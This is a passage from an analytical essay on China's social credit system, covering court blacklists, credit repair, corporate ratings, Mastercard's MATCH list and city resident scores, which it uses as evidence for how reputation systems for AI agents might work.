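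The notice still lets officials base new blacklists and new penalties on a central policy document instead of a law. The 23 measures published later that month allow this only for new blacklists. In the 2025 edition, the blacklists for abuse of public rental housing and for serious misconduct on the internet cited only the State Council's planning outline for 2014 to 2020. That edition covered about 40 blacklists, including lists for unpaid migrant workers' wages, evasion of military service and cheating in applications for professional titles. Provinces and cities can also add penalties that apply only locally, if local legislation provides for them. The catalogues have therefore limited the penalties officials can impose on listed people more than the number of lists.

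### An insincere apology

In 2017, Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch described the case of Li Xiaolin, a lawyer. A court had ordered Li to apologise to someone, and he believed he had done so in writing. The court considered the apology insincere and put him on the blacklist in 2015. He found out in 2016, when he tried to buy a plane ticket home from a work trip and couldn't.

On this account, Li learned of the listing from an airline, although the court's rules require it to serve its decision on the debtor. The court also listed him over the sincerity of an apology, which is a matter of opinion, whereas a judge can check whether 300,000 yuan has been paid. A flight ban is usually meant to stop a debtor from spending money that belongs to the creditor, but that reason doesn't apply here because Li's plaintiff was waiting for an apology. This is one case, as told by a human rights organisation,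 and it can't show how common such listings are. It does show that the list can enforce any court order, including an order about what someone must say.

A person in Li's position can ask the court that listed him to correct the entry, and it has 15 days to decide. If it refuses, he can apply to the next higher court, which has another 15 days. The listing stays in force in the meantime, so even a successful challenge can leave him under travel restrictions for a month.

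### Getting off the list

The furniture dealer can get off the blacklist more easily because she owes a fixed sum. Once she pays in full, the court has three working days to delete her entry. It must also delete the entry if she carries out a settlement with her creditor, if the creditor asks for removal and the court agrees, or if repeated searches after enforcement is suspended find nothing to seize.

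*最高法：2025年新納入失信名單233.98萬人次，連續兩年下降*, a January 2026 report by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通通訊社, gives the newest annual counts. Courts made 2,339,800 new listings in 2025 and cleared 2,669,600, so removals exceeded additions by about 330,000. These figures count listings, and one person can have several. New listings fell by 117,000 even though enforcement cases increased. The Supreme People's Court's enforcement bureau attributes the fall to stricter checks before anyone goes on the list. According to the court's annual report, the number of people on the list fell by 5.2%, after falling for the first time in 2024.

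For the dealer, deletion from the court's list solves only part of the problem. Other agencies may have their own records of her, and private credit services may have copied the entry. The Chinese name for clearing up such records is credit repair, a procedure for having a record of misconduct removed or no longer shown. In 2025 the State Council's general office issued a plan to unify it, and in November the planning agency followed with detailed rules, the *信用修复管理办法* (2025), which took effect on 1 April 2026. They sort misconduct into three grades:

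| Grade | Examples | Time on public display |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A warning or a small fine | Normally none, at most 3 months |
| Ordinary | A larger fine or confiscation | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | A blacklisting or the loss of a licence | 1 to 3 years |

Once the minimum period is over, anyone who has corrected the problem can apply for repair free of charge through a single website, Credit China. The website sends the application to the agency that made the record, and the applicant should normally hear back within ten working days. If the agency approves the repair, the website stops showing the record, the national platform stops sharing it, and the agencies concerned must lift their penalties. Private credit services that take data from Credit China must update their copies, and can lose access if they are slow to do so. An applicant who submits false documents gets a new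 record that stays on display for three years, and can't repair the old one during that time.

The rules do not name the court's list, which has its own removal procedure. They also benefit individuals less visibly than companies, because Credit China already does not publicly display most records about individuals. But they address a weakness of joint punishment. Once a finding has spread to dozens of databases, correcting it at the source does not help unless the correction spreads too.

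The agency that made the record also decides whether to repair it and hears any objection, so an applicant who thinks the agency was wrong must first persuade that same agency. According to *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the Economic Daily, true repair never deletes historical facts and only changes their status from unrepaired to repaired. Officials can therefore keep a file they no longer show to anyone, and later rules could allow its use again. An operator of a reputation system for AI agents would also have to choose between hiding old records and destroying them.

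The central bank took a simpler approach to small bank debts, and borrowers didn't have to apply. Under its one-off scheme of December 2025, credit reports no longer show overdue amounts of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid in full by the end of March 2026. The scheme covers only the financial credit database, so it wouldn't help anyone get off the court's list.

### Does the list make people pay?

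Chinese courts defend the list by saying they could not enforce their judgments without it. Enforcement was a real problem. Cao (2018), in *Pressure builds for court losers to obey verdicts*, calls unenforced rulings the top public complaint about the aftermath of lawsuits, and reports that the court thought its measures had largely eased the problem by the end of 2017. A list might also work where seizure fails, because a court can take only what it can find, but a debtor who has hidden her money can't enjoy it if she is unable to fly, buy a flat or stay in a decent hotel. The restrictions most affect debtors who have money to spend, and those are the ones a court wants to reach.

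As evidence, the court says that 18.65 million debtors have met their obligations under the pressure of credit penalties since the system began. This figure has no comparison group, and some of them would have paid anyway, for instance because a house sale went through or the court was about to seize their car. To measure the list's effect, researchers would have to compare listed debtors with similar unlisted ones.

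An experiment in the United States suggests what such a comparison might find. Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano sent letters to more than 34,000 people in three states who owed taxes and whose names were already on public lists. They varied the letters to make some recipients' debts more visible to neighbours than others'. The added exposure made people with debts below $2,500 more likely to pay, but had no significant effect on those who owed more. If shame works the same way in China, publication alone would do little to recover the dealer's $43,000 debt. The Chinese list also imposes travel bans and exclusions, which the experiment did not test, so it may well be more effective than shame alone.

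The Chinese figures for 2025 don't show whether enforcement depends on listing either. Courts made fewer new listings and their enforcement caseload grew by over 15%, yet the share of civil judgments that people obeyed voluntarily rose by 2.7 percentage points. This suggests that enforcement may not depend on listing, but debtors who pay early to stay off the list would produce the same pattern. The caseload has kept growing since. The Supreme People's Court (2026) counted 9.41 million enforcement cases in the first nine months of 2026, another increase of about 10%.

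The claim that courts had no alternative is also harder to defend now. They search for hidden assets together with more than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the aviation authority. In 2025 they moved 268,000 stuck cases to a different or higher court, and resolved or made real progress on 105,000 of them. They convicted 4,461 people of refusing to comply with judgments, or about one for every 520 new listings. The large gap is in help for people who can't pay. China has no nationwide personal bankruptcy law, and local pilots in places such as Shenzhen and Zhejiang have given relief to only a little over a thousand honest debtors. The city of Xiamen took on 11 cases in the first four months of its scheme.

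Even if the list works, the defence mainly supports the limits on luxury spending, which restrict how the debtor spends money owed to someone else. It gives much less support to barring the dealer from a senior company post or a government job, since she would repay the debt from her salary.

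## Ratings and blacklists of companies

Foreign coverage of social credit is mostly about people, but the Chinese government has put more of its effort into companies. *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2023) cites a 2021 report by the think tank MERICS on this point. The system covers every business registered in China, including foreign ones, from listed groups to neighbourhood barbers.

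Companies are also the closest existing parallel to AI agents. A company is an artificial actor that exists because somebody registered it. It acts for people who may stay in the background and who can close it and open another. The state has to give a company an identity before anyone can keep a record on it.

### One code per company

In 2015 China began issuing every organisation a unified social credit code of 18 characters, replacing the separate numbers used by the business register, the tax office and other agencies. The first two characters show the type of registering authority and the type of organisation. The next six give the place of registration, the next nine identify the organisation, and the last is a check character for detecting typing errors. A company keeps its code when it changes its name or moves, and no other organisation receives the code after the company closes.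 A tax penalty, a failed hygiene inspection and a lost lawsuit therefore end up in one file, even if the three agencies don't know about each other's cases.

The weakness is that the code identifies a registration, and registering a company is cheap. If the owners of a company with a bad record close it and register another, the new company gets a new code with no record attached. The owners lose anything they can't transfer, such as licences or a well-known brand, but a small trading firm may have little of either. This is one reason Chinese records also track the people who run a company.

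### Lists and inspections

The State Administration for Market Regulation, which supervises the company register, keeps two lists that cover all industries. A company goes on the abnormal operations list for lapses such as failing to file its annual report or being unreachable at its registered address. The other list is for serious violations of the law. Anyone can see both in the public register, along with fines and bad results from spot checks. Under the market regulator's rules on credit repair, in force since 25 December 2025, a company that has corrected the problem can apply to be removed from a list, and the regulator must then lift the measures that came with the listing.

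Other regulators keep lists for their own industries, such as food or medicine. According to Lin and Milhaupt, national agencies set the criteria, and the agency's branch where a company is registered decides whether the company meets them. Through joint punishment, a listed company may have trouble getting permits, borrowing or issuing shares. In some situations, companies will have to monitor the credit files of their suppliers and partners. This requirement is a weaker form of Rönn's rule, under which a participant loses points for dealing with a low scorer.

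Blacklists cover only the worst offenders. Regulators use ratings to decide how closely to supervise other companies. In guidance issued in 2019, the State Council told regulators to supervise highly rated companies less, and to warn low-rated ones and supervise them more.

Suppose a city has 2,000 restaurants and enough inspectors for 1,000 visits a year. If it treats all restaurants alike, each gets a visit every two years. If it uses 400 of those visits to inspect the 200 restaurants with the worst records twice a year, the other 1,800 get one every three years. This is probably the easiest use of ratings to defend. The inspectors have to choose somehow, and a restaurant with an undeserved bad rating only gets some extra visits, which also give it a chance to show that the rating is wrong. But inspectors who come six times as often will find more faults, even in a kitchen no dirtier than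 the others, so a restaurant's rating can stay low partly because it was low before.

By June 2026, China's tax administration had evaluated 54.67 million businesses that year, 4.9 million more than in 2025, according to *Market entities' credit performance up* (Li, 2026). The administration classed 47.11 million of them, or 86%, as creditworthy and gave 14.4% the top grade. A registry that covered AI agents across a whole economy might have to work on a similar scale.

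### The plan of March 2026

Until recently each agency and many local governments rated companies by their own rules. On 29 March 2026 the State Council's general office issued the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, which is meant to combine these ratings.

The plan distinguishes ratings by public bodies, which reflect how well a company obeys laws and regulations, from ratings by private credit agencies and industry associations, which reflect the risk that it will default. For the public ratings, the planning agency (NDRC) rates each company's overall record. Each industry's regulator then rates the companies in its field and factors the NDRC's rating into its own, with a weight it chooses. Grades run from A to D, and companies must be re-evaluated within a year. A company with a D overall cannot get an A in its industry.

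A dairy with a spotless hygiene record might have a D overall because of unpaid taxes and illegal dumping, and the food regulator then couldn't give it an A. The case for the rule is that a company that ignores the tax office may well cut corners elsewhere, and that a top grade would look odd on a company that breaks the law. But this relies on the link between compliance in different areas of law, which Daum doubts. If the link is weak, the rule draws inspectors away from dirtier dairies. The rule is mild, since the dairy can still get a B. The weights could matter more, because the plan doesn't limit how much the overall grade can count towards an industry grade.

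The plan also encourages private organisations to use the public grades. Credit agencies may build them into their own ratings, and banks may use them to decide whether to lend, how much interest to charge and what collateral to ask for. The dairy's unpaid taxes could therefore lower its overall grade, its industry grade and its private credit rating. A bank that looks at all three may think it has three separate warnings, when they all come from the same tax bill. Any set of reputation systems that use one another's ratings has this problem, and it gets harder to notice as the number of ratings grows.

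The *Implementation Plan* also encourages online platforms to send more customers to trustworthy companies. It repeats the call for joint penalties across platforms from the 23 measures of 2025.

However, the plan prohibits regions and government departments from using ratings as a pretext to set up unlawful barriers to entry, protect local companies or interfere in companies' own dealings. It also bars them from reducing the public services to which a company is legally entitled. So a city may not cut off water to a dairy graded D or reserve the city's market for a local competitor.

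The prohibition covers only barriers that break the rules, so restrictions with a basis in law remain possible. It also binds public bodies but not platforms. If all the big platforms shut out a merchant, the merchant faces a barrier at least as high as a refused permit. Under the plan, businesses use the ratings voluntarily and are responsible for how they use them, but the merchant has no such choice if most platforms use them.

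A company that disputes its public grade can appeal to the department that issued it. The department must handle the appeal promptly and correct any errors it finds, but the plan sets no deadline and provides no outside reviewer. Private raters must also accept objections and may not charge for corrections. After a successful credit repair, both public and private raters must use the updated information in their evaluations.

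Local governments lose much of their freedom to invent ratings. If an industry's national regulator has no common rules, local governments should in principle not rate companies in that industry. If they think a rating is absolutely necessary, the regulator must approve their rules first. The regulators have until the end of 2026 to find and clean up local ratings that ignore the national rules. As with the ratings of residents, the central government is reining in local officials. But the reform also makes the remaining grades matter in more places. A company could once escape a bad local rating by doing business in the next province, but a national grade will still count there.

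### What earned points in Zhejiang

The best evidence on what such ratings reward comes from Zhejiang, a rich coastal province. By June 2021 its government had scored 3 million businesses, and it was then the only province that published the results. Lin and Milhaupt collected the scores of all 531 companies that were headquartered there and had A-shares (the main class of shares on mainland exchanges) listed as of 1 July 2021.

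A company could get up to 1,000 points in five categories:

| Category | Maximum | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 80 | Deductions for abnormal operations, or for directors and controllers with bad records |
| Finance and taxation | 195 | Deductions for unpaid debts, taxes and social insurance |
| Governance | 90 | Deductions for poor inspections and accidents |
| Compliance | 450 | Deductions for official penalties and crimes |
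| Social responsibility | 185 | Points added for government awards, redlistings, donations and volunteering |

The average company scored 864 points, and 74% of companies reached the 850 needed for the top rating, "excellent". In each of the first four categories, the average company got more than 96% of the available points, but in social responsibility it got only 38%, or about 71 of 185. That category accounts for more than four-fifths of the points the average company missed.

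The first four categories add up to only 815 points, so a company with a perfect legal and financial record but no awards, redlistings or good works would have been rated "good", one step below the top. To be rated "excellent", it needed at least 35 points for social responsibility, and many of those depended on the approval of the state or the Party. Donations had to go to organisations the authorities recognised, and volunteering had to be in Party-approved activities.

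Lin and Milhaupt used regressions to estimate how companies' scores varied with characteristics such as political connections, holding constant size, age, industry, city and other factors. They included the 414 companies listed before March 2018, because their data on executives ended then. They counted a company as politically connected if its chief executive or at least one director had held certain government or Party posts at or above the rank of division, the third of six levels in the bureaucracy. By this definition, 54% of the companies were connected.

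Connected companies had significantly higher total scores, but when Lin and Milhaupt examined the five categories separately, the advantage appeared only in social responsibility. They found no evidence that connected companies obeyed the law better or were more reliable in business. Companies with heavy debts scored lower, as one would expect of a credit system. Profitability made no significant difference, and neither did state ownership once the other factors were included. Companies that were quick to write a role for the Party into their charters didn't have higher total scores either, and they scored lower on finance and taxation.

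These results come from one province on one date, and listed companies are not typical of the 3 million businesses Zhejiang had scored. The study also can't show whether officials favoured companies with friends in government or whether those companies gave more and applied for more awards. But the published criteria openly gave points for official approval, so the pattern could arise without anyone tampering with a score. A supplier who checked the score to see whether a customer pays its bills was partly seeing how well the customer got on with the authorities. Other controllers could build their own preferences into a score in the same way.

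The 2026 plan may reduce this problem, since it defines public ratings in terms of obedience to laws and regulations. But it also lets agencies add other information from their work if they think it reflects a company's credit, so the effect depends largely on the criteria each regulator writes.

### From the company to the people who run it

Suppose the furniture dealer in the court case had borrowed the 300,000 yuan through a company. If the company didn't repay the money, the court could issue a spending order against it. Only people use plane tickets and golf clubs, so an order against the company alone would achieve little. The court's rules therefore extend the order to the company's legal representative (the individual whom every Chinese company must name to act on its behalf), the main person in charge, anyone directly responsible for the failure to pay, and whoever actually controls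 the company.

The dealer is probably all four of these, and she is again barred from planes and the fastest trains, although this time the company owes the debt. She can ask the court to let her travel for private reasons with her own money, and it should agree if her claim proves true. The rules don't make her pay the company's debt, so she formally still has limited liability, but they give her a strong personal reason to find the money.

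Lin and Milhaupt write that when a company is blacklisted, so are its legal representative and the individuals directly responsible. This is out of date for the Supreme People's Court's list, which follows different rules from regulators' lists. In December 2019 the court told lower courts not to list a company's managers or controllers because of the company's default, though orders restricting spending can still cover them.

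The system works less fairly when the legal representative is an employee. A hired manager with no shares can lose the right to fly because of the owner's debts. Under the court's 2019 guidance, resigning frees him only if the company has a genuine business reason for replacing him and he proves that he neither controls the company nor was directly responsible for the failure to pay. The restrictions then pass to his successor. An owner who expects trouble therefore has a reason to appoint a cousin or a driver as legal representative. Extending the order to the person who really controls the company is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the court can identify that person.

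A person's bad record can also count against a company that appoints him. In Zhejiang, a company lost points if a director or controller had failed to obey a court judgment or had committed what an agency classed as a seriously dishonest act.

This is direct evidence for premise 2, that the parts of a reputation system for artificial actors can serve to rate people. Chinese officials didn't have to repurpose anything to go from rating companies to rating people. They needed a human being behind the company because a company is easy to replace and hard to punish, and an AI agent is even easier to replace and harder to punish. The evidence is limited, though, because the dealer's travel ban comes from one debt and ends when the company pays it, and nobody has turned her company's record into a general judgment of her character.

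### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

Private companies outside China also keep blacklists of businesses. One of the most powerful is MATCH, a Mastercard database shared by acquirers, the banks and similar institutions that process card payments for merchants. A shop needs an acquirer to take cards. Acquirers that drop a merchant for certain reasons must report it to MATCH, and every acquirer must check MATCH before signing up a new merchant.

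Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), the acquirer makes the entry, or an approved payment company does so under the acquirer's responsibility. The deadline is five calendar days after either side decides to end the relationship. The acquirer needs only "reason to believe" that one of the listed grounds applies. These include fraud, illegal transactions, too many payments reversed after customer complaints (chargebacks), insolvency and failure to meet data security standards. Even a merchant whose identity has been stolen can be listed, under a separate code used so that other acquirers take extra care.

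Some grounds for listing require no bad intent. *Terminated merchant files*, a guide by the payment processor Stripe, gives the example of a business with 125 Mastercard sales in a month and six chargebacks worth $6,250 in total. Its chargeback rate is 4.8%, above the 1% threshold in the guide and the 1.5% threshold in Mastercard's 2025 rules. If its acquirer drops it, the business qualifies for listing, even if it later wins all six disputes.

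MATCH handles replaceable companies much as China does. An entry can name up to five of the merchant's owners, and a search looks for matches with their names, home addresses, phone numbers, and national identity or social security numbers. It also finds names that sound alike, such as "Lee" and "Leigh", or that differ by a likely typing error. An owner who closes a listed shop and opens another under a new name will probably still be found. A stranger with a similar name may also come up, so acquirers have to confirm that a match is the right person.

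Mastercard tells acquirers that they may accept a merchant on the list, but according to Stripe, most processors automatically reject listed businesses and their owners. Stripe itself generally won't take them. This is sensible for each processor, because one more customer is worth little and a fraudulent one could be expensive. But when nearly all of them reason this way, the result is close to a ban that no one decided to impose.

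Acquirers also have more incentive to list a merchant than not to. An acquirer that fails to report a merchant risks a penalty from Mastercard and may lose a case brought by the next acquirer that takes the merchant on. Mastercard does penalise acquirers that leave errors uncorrected or threaten merchants with listing to collect minor debts. Still, an acquirer in doubt may find it safer to list the merchant, because the merchant suffers most of the harm from a wrong entry.

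MATCH deletes entries after five years. An entry can be removed earlier only if the acquirer made it by mistake, or if the merchant was listed for poor data security and has since met the standard. A merchant that refunds every customer and fixes the cause of its chargebacks still has to wait out the five years. In this respect MATCH is harsher than the Chinese court's list, which a debtor can leave by paying.

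To challenge an entry, the merchant writes to the acquirer that made it, which has 30 days to respond. If the acquirer refuses, Mastercard's removal procedure provides no independent body that can overrule it. The merchant can go to Mastercard itself only in data security cases, with a certificate from an approved examiner. According to Stripe, entries in Visa's equivalent database also last five years, merchants can't appeal to Visa directly, and the bank that made an entry can remove it only if it was an error.

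The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments industry, describes a case that shows the dangers of leaving the decision to one acquirer. The acquirer dropped a well-known merchant at the centre of a public controversy and listed it for fraud, although there had been no fraud. It later withdrew the entry and admitted that its only concern had been reputation. The case shows that a blacklist can be misused without the involvement of a government, or even a decision by whoever runs the database. The magazine doesn't name the merchant, and a single anonymous case can't show how often this happens.

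MATCH is much narrower than the Chinese system. It covers one service, the reasons for listing mostly concern payments, and a listed owner can still fly and send his children to private school. But a shop that sells only online may not survive if it can't accept cards. Limiting a blacklist to one sector therefore protects listed businesses less when that sector provides something every business needs. An AI agent that buys and sells for its principal will also need a way to pay.

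## City programmes that score residents

Mastercard's list deals mostly with payments, while a city score combines conduct from many parts of a resident's life into a single number. These programmes are the closest thing in China to the popular image of a citizen score, although each city runs its own.

Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas's *Trusting by Numbers* (2024) found that only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had a programme that collected data on residents' behaviour and combined rewards with punishments. It examines one of them closely, a county-level city of a million people in the northeast, under the pseudonym Meritown. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, summarises the findings in a brief, *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*. Meritown is known as a national model, and its programme tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other in China, so it is an extreme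 example of a city programme.

Liu and Rona-Tas worked mainly from the city's 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other local policy documents. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed life in three communities and interviewed over 100 residents and officials. They compared the scoring rules with two databases of Chinese law to find out which penalised acts were already unlawful.

### How Meritown keeps score

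Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which is level A on an eight-level scale from AAA to D. The score is linked to the person's national identity number. The office that runs the scheme answers to the local Party secretary and the mayor. The office gets data from the traffic police, banks and other bodies, and staff of village and residential committees report everyday behaviour such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents can appeal online.

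Of the regulation's 389 rules, 124 add points and 265 deduct them. People rated AAA get benefits such as a discount on their heating bills, while those rated D face police monitoring. The monitoring is much more troubling than a lost discount, because the police are watching someone because of their point total rather than a suspected crime.

For 71 severe offences, the city lowers a resident's level immediately, without relying on points. A conviction for drunk driving takes someone from AAA to B. Political offences are the largest group, at 25% of the 71, and 67% of those (about 12 offences) involve petitioning the local government, which is legal but which local officials often discourage. These percentages are shares of the offences listed in the regulation, so they show what the city wanted to discourage but not how often it penalised anyone.

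### Three hundred hours of volunteering

Apart from the severe offences, Meritown puts very different acts on one scale:

| Act | Points |
|---|---|
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |

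A resident who abuses a family member and then volunteers for 300 hours is back at 1,000 points, the same score as a neighbour who has done neither. Anyone who sees only the score can't tell the two residents apart. A kindergarten that wants to hire one of them needs to know about the abuse, which is just as relevant after the volunteering. A charity would like to know about the 300 hours, but it can't learn about them from the score either.

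A common scale also lets residents offset every offence with a fixed amount of volunteering. At six hours per point, a resident can make up for not wearing a mask with 60 hours, and a teacher can make up for private tutoring with 120. The regulation implies that going without a mask is a fifth as bad as abusing a relative, though perhaps nobody in Meritown ever decided that. It also equates abuse with a bankruptcy, which may involve no wrongdoing. A court would consider intent and context, as SCCEI points out.

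The scheme also does nothing for the victim of abuse. An abuser in Meritown can recover his points by helping strangers, whereas a debtor gets off the court's blacklist by paying the person he owes.

None of these problems arises in the donation game, which has only one kind of good act, so one number can summarise a player's conduct. The theory supports keeping a record of a particular kind of cooperation, but it does not support adding up 389 kinds of behaviour. A single rating for a purchasing agent would also combine unlike things if prompt payments could make up for leaking a supplier's designs.

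A city could let old records expire, or rate different areas of conduct separately, without letting one kind of act cancel another. It could therefore give people a way to recover from their mistakes without using a common scale, though any summary of their conduct would still leave things out. Meritown's treatment of drunk driving suggests that its officials didn't want points to settle everything.

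Residents of Yiwu, a city in Zhejiang province, could offset offences by donating money. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, report that a donation of 3,000 to 10,000 yuan earned two points and a larger one earned three. Residents lost one point for ignoring a traffic signal, so a donation of 3,000 yuan (about $415) could offset two such offences. Chen and Grossklags argue that these rules turn moral behaviour into a commodity and favour people who can afford to donate. That advantage was limited, since a donation of a million yuan earned only one point more than a donation of 3,000. The rules date from 2017, before the national planning agency told cities to keep red-light offences out of personal credit records, so they may no longer apply.

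### Rules that change with the campaign

The law already penalised 66% of the acts for which Meritown deducted points, and 83% of the severe offences. In these cases, the score added a second penalty to the legal one. The city used the remaining third of its deductions to extend its authority into moral and social matters that the law did not regulate.

Scoring rules are also easier to change than laws. Meritown quickly added rules on masks and disease control during the pandemic, and it added more rewards for volunteering during a civic engagement campaign. Speed is useful in an epidemic, but these additions are also function creep. The city already had the scores, the identity numbers and the people who report on their neighbours, so officials only had to add to the list of rules. This supports premise 3 of the cautionary argument, that an existing system will come under pressure to cover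 more.

The city watches its own employees most closely. They lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and they must earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion. Since 2020, volunteering has been the only way to earn these bonus points, so an official's volunteer hours probably reflect ambition as much as public spirit. In return, government workers have more ways to reach the top levels. Ordinary citizens depend mostly on small rewards, such as two points for ten hours of volunteering.

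Rural residents do worst, facing 28% of the penalties but getting only 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. These must be shares of the rules aimed at particular groups, because 81% of the reward rules and 67% of the penalty rules apply to everyone. The difference in actual scores may therefore be smaller than it looks from these percentages. Even so, a farmer and a city dweller who behave equally well could end up with different totals because the city dweller has more chances to earn points.

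### Egrets and jasmine

Two cities in the southeastern province of Fujian chose a much milder design. Xiamen launched its Bailu score, named after the egret, in April 2018, and Fuzhou followed in June with the Moli score, named after jasmine. A researcher writing for Digital Asia Hub visited the cities twice in spring 2019 with a group from Peking University and interviewed the officials and companies behind the scores.

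Residents choose whether to join. Scores run from 0 to 1,000, and in Fuzhou a new member starts with 500. The data comes only from public bodies and state-owned enterprises, more than 630 of them in Fuzhou, so online purchases and social media posts don't affect the score. Members can raise their scores by paying social insurance on time, giving blood, volunteering or using public transport. Being a teacher or a doctor also raises the score, so it partly reflects occupation as well as behaviour.

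Members lose points only for breaking the law. A Fuzhou document of November 2018 listed nearly 50 offences, with deductions from 5 points for the most minor to 150 for the worst. A low score brought no direct penalty in either city, and officials said they had no plans to introduce one because they lacked a legal basis. Offenders still faced the usual legal penalties, but beyond those they only missed out on the benefits.

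Those benefits were modest. Xiamen's public library waived its deposit, and Fuzhou's subway gave a 20% discount to people with scores of 686 or more. One district office in Fuzhou also had an express line for people with scores above 683, who often waited half as long as everybody else. The express line is harder to defend than the library's offer, because a scheme without penalties can still make low scorers worse off when the reward is scarce. If an office with four clerks reserves one for high scorers, everyone else has to share the other three, whereas waiving one reader's deposit doesn't make other readers worse off.

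Neither score can have had much influence on behaviour. About 1.7 million of Fuzhou's 6.9 million residents had signed up, but several told the visitors that they had a score only because they used the city's app to ride the subway. In Xiamen, 210,059 of 4.1 million people had joined, and the visitors met nobody outside the library who had heard of the score.

### Which programmes survive

Chen and Grossklags made the broadest comparison of city scores, using public documents and apps that they examined between February and May 2024. They found 56 systems for scoring individuals, 55 run by cities and one by the province of Hainan, all started between 2017 and 2022. Liu and Rona-Tas counted only 19, probably in part because the 56 include schemes that offer only rewards. Even so, 55 is a small share of China's nearly 700 cities at the prefecture and county levels. Hangzhou's score had over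 five million registered users, but others, such as those in Hohhot, Anqing and Xianning, barely functioned and had no clear structure or scoring method.

Most of these programmes now work mainly through rewards, such as cheaper parking and hospital treatment without paying upfront. Their published rules often don't mention any penalty for a low score. This agrees with *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS (updated May 2022), which concluded that cities had ended the pilots that used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires, or had made them voluntary. The 23 national measures of March 2025 likewise mention only rewards as a use for ratings of individuals.

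The typical surviving programme is probably closer to Fuzhou's than to Meritown's. But Chen and Grossklags warn that local governments may also apply rules they don't publish, so a programme with no published penalties may still have some. Meritown's current position is unclear because the fieldwork there ended in 2022. It should have dropped its rules against petitioning, since the national directory of December 2021 told agencies not to record petitions, but it is not known whether police still monitor people at level D.

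Chen and Grossklags also describe participation as compulsory, which can't be true everywhere. Xiamen is among their 56 systems, and its residents signed up by choice in 2019. Both descriptions would be partly right if a city calculated a score for every adult but required people to register before they could see or use it.

Resident scores haven't spread further partly because local officials have little to gain from them. For *Hobbling Big Brother* (2021), Tsai, Wang and Lin interviewed 23 people in an eastern city they call City Z, including six officials who worked on social credit. The central government had named City Z a model for other cities, yet the city's officials had done little to score the public. They regarded this as the most politically risky part of the policy and concentrated on businesses, where progress was safer. An official in another city told the researchers that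 he couldn't work out what "credit" was supposed to mean.

The central government also encourages cities to focus on companies. Each month it scores cities out of 100 on their social credit work. According to Chen and Grossklags, 53 of the points depend on how cities use the system, mainly with companies, and the index has no separate item for scoring residents. A city can lose many points for using credit records for too many purposes. Premise 3 therefore fits Meritown better than it fits the country as a whole, because most cities could easily widen their scores but had stronger reasons to work on companies.

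In 2022, however, ten cities agreed to work towards recognising one another's personal scores, so that a resident with a high score in one could get benefits in the others. If many more cities joined, China could have something close to national scoring of individuals without creating a national score. The ten cities would first have to resolve legal and technical differences, and a good score in one city might reflect conduct that another doesn't count.

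### From recorded acts to predicted ones

Most of the points in these programmes depend on something a person has already done, such as paying a bill late or giving blood. In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral student in law at Sichuan University, warned that AI could change this. His article in the Journal of Sichuan Normal University came out of a state-funded project on social governance. According to UA.News' *Chinese legal scholar*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, Lin defines social rating as government bodies using big data and predictive algorithms to turn people's activities into numbers, predict what they might do, and make decisions about them.

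Lin thinks that such ratings could help governments anticipate risks and direct resources to people who need them. He worries that, without strict data rules and proper oversight, detailed profiles of citizens could turn a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. According to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns*, he also points out that a rating can affect someone's healthcare or access to loans even if it doesn't formally change any legal right.

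Some cities have shown an interest in more advanced scoring methods, which is a warning but not evidence of a national plan. Neither Xiamen nor Fuzhou used machine learning in 2019, but both governments told Digital Asia Hub that they were working on it and hoped to emulate Alipay's Sesame Credit. Hangzhou has set up a big data laboratory to refine its secret scoring formula.

A prediction is harder to challenge than a record. A resident who loses ten points for not wearing a mask can argue that she was wearing one, but if a model places her in a high-risk group, she has no event to dispute. She would have to challenge the data or the model, and she may not know what either contains.

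Prediction can also weaken deterrence, the usual reason for having a reputation system, because the less a rating depends on what people do, the less reason they have to behave well. In the donation game, a player who refuses to help is certain to get a bad score, and this deters refusal if q is greater than c/b. Suppose instead, for illustration, that a model bases its ratings largely on people's jobs, finances and friends. Someone who has just helped gets a good rating 90% of the time, and someone who has just refused gets one 60% of the time. Refusing now lowers the chance of a good rating by only 0.3, so the expected loss from refusing falls from qb to 0.3qb. If b is 5 and c is 1, q must exceed 0.67 instead of 0.2. If b is 1.25, even complete information isn't enough to make helping worthwhile.

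This objection doesn't apply when the aim is to find people who need help. Lin gives the example of a platform in Anhui province that combines data from different agencies to identify poor households and improve welfare delivery. The platform doesn't have to deter anyone, so it matters much less whether people can change their rating by changing their behaviour, though a mistake could still leave a family without support.

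## Reputation systems now being built for AI agents

Premise 1 of the cautionary argument holds that selecting cooperative agents requires lasting identities, shared records and penalties by third parties. Developers have begun to build reputation systems for AI agents, so we can test this premise against real designs. The design with the best public data is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep jointly. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) designed it to let agents from different organisations find and trust one another without a prior relationship. The official page still marks the standard as a draft, but its registries have been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, since early February.

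The standard describes three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, as a token that the owner can transfer, and links it to a file that describes the agent's services and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. The Validation Registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who repeat the job and have a deposit at risk, or by cryptographic proof. De Rossi and colleagues want security to rise with the stakes, from ordering a pizza, where client ratings might be enough, to a medical diagnosis.

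### One rating, from submission to use

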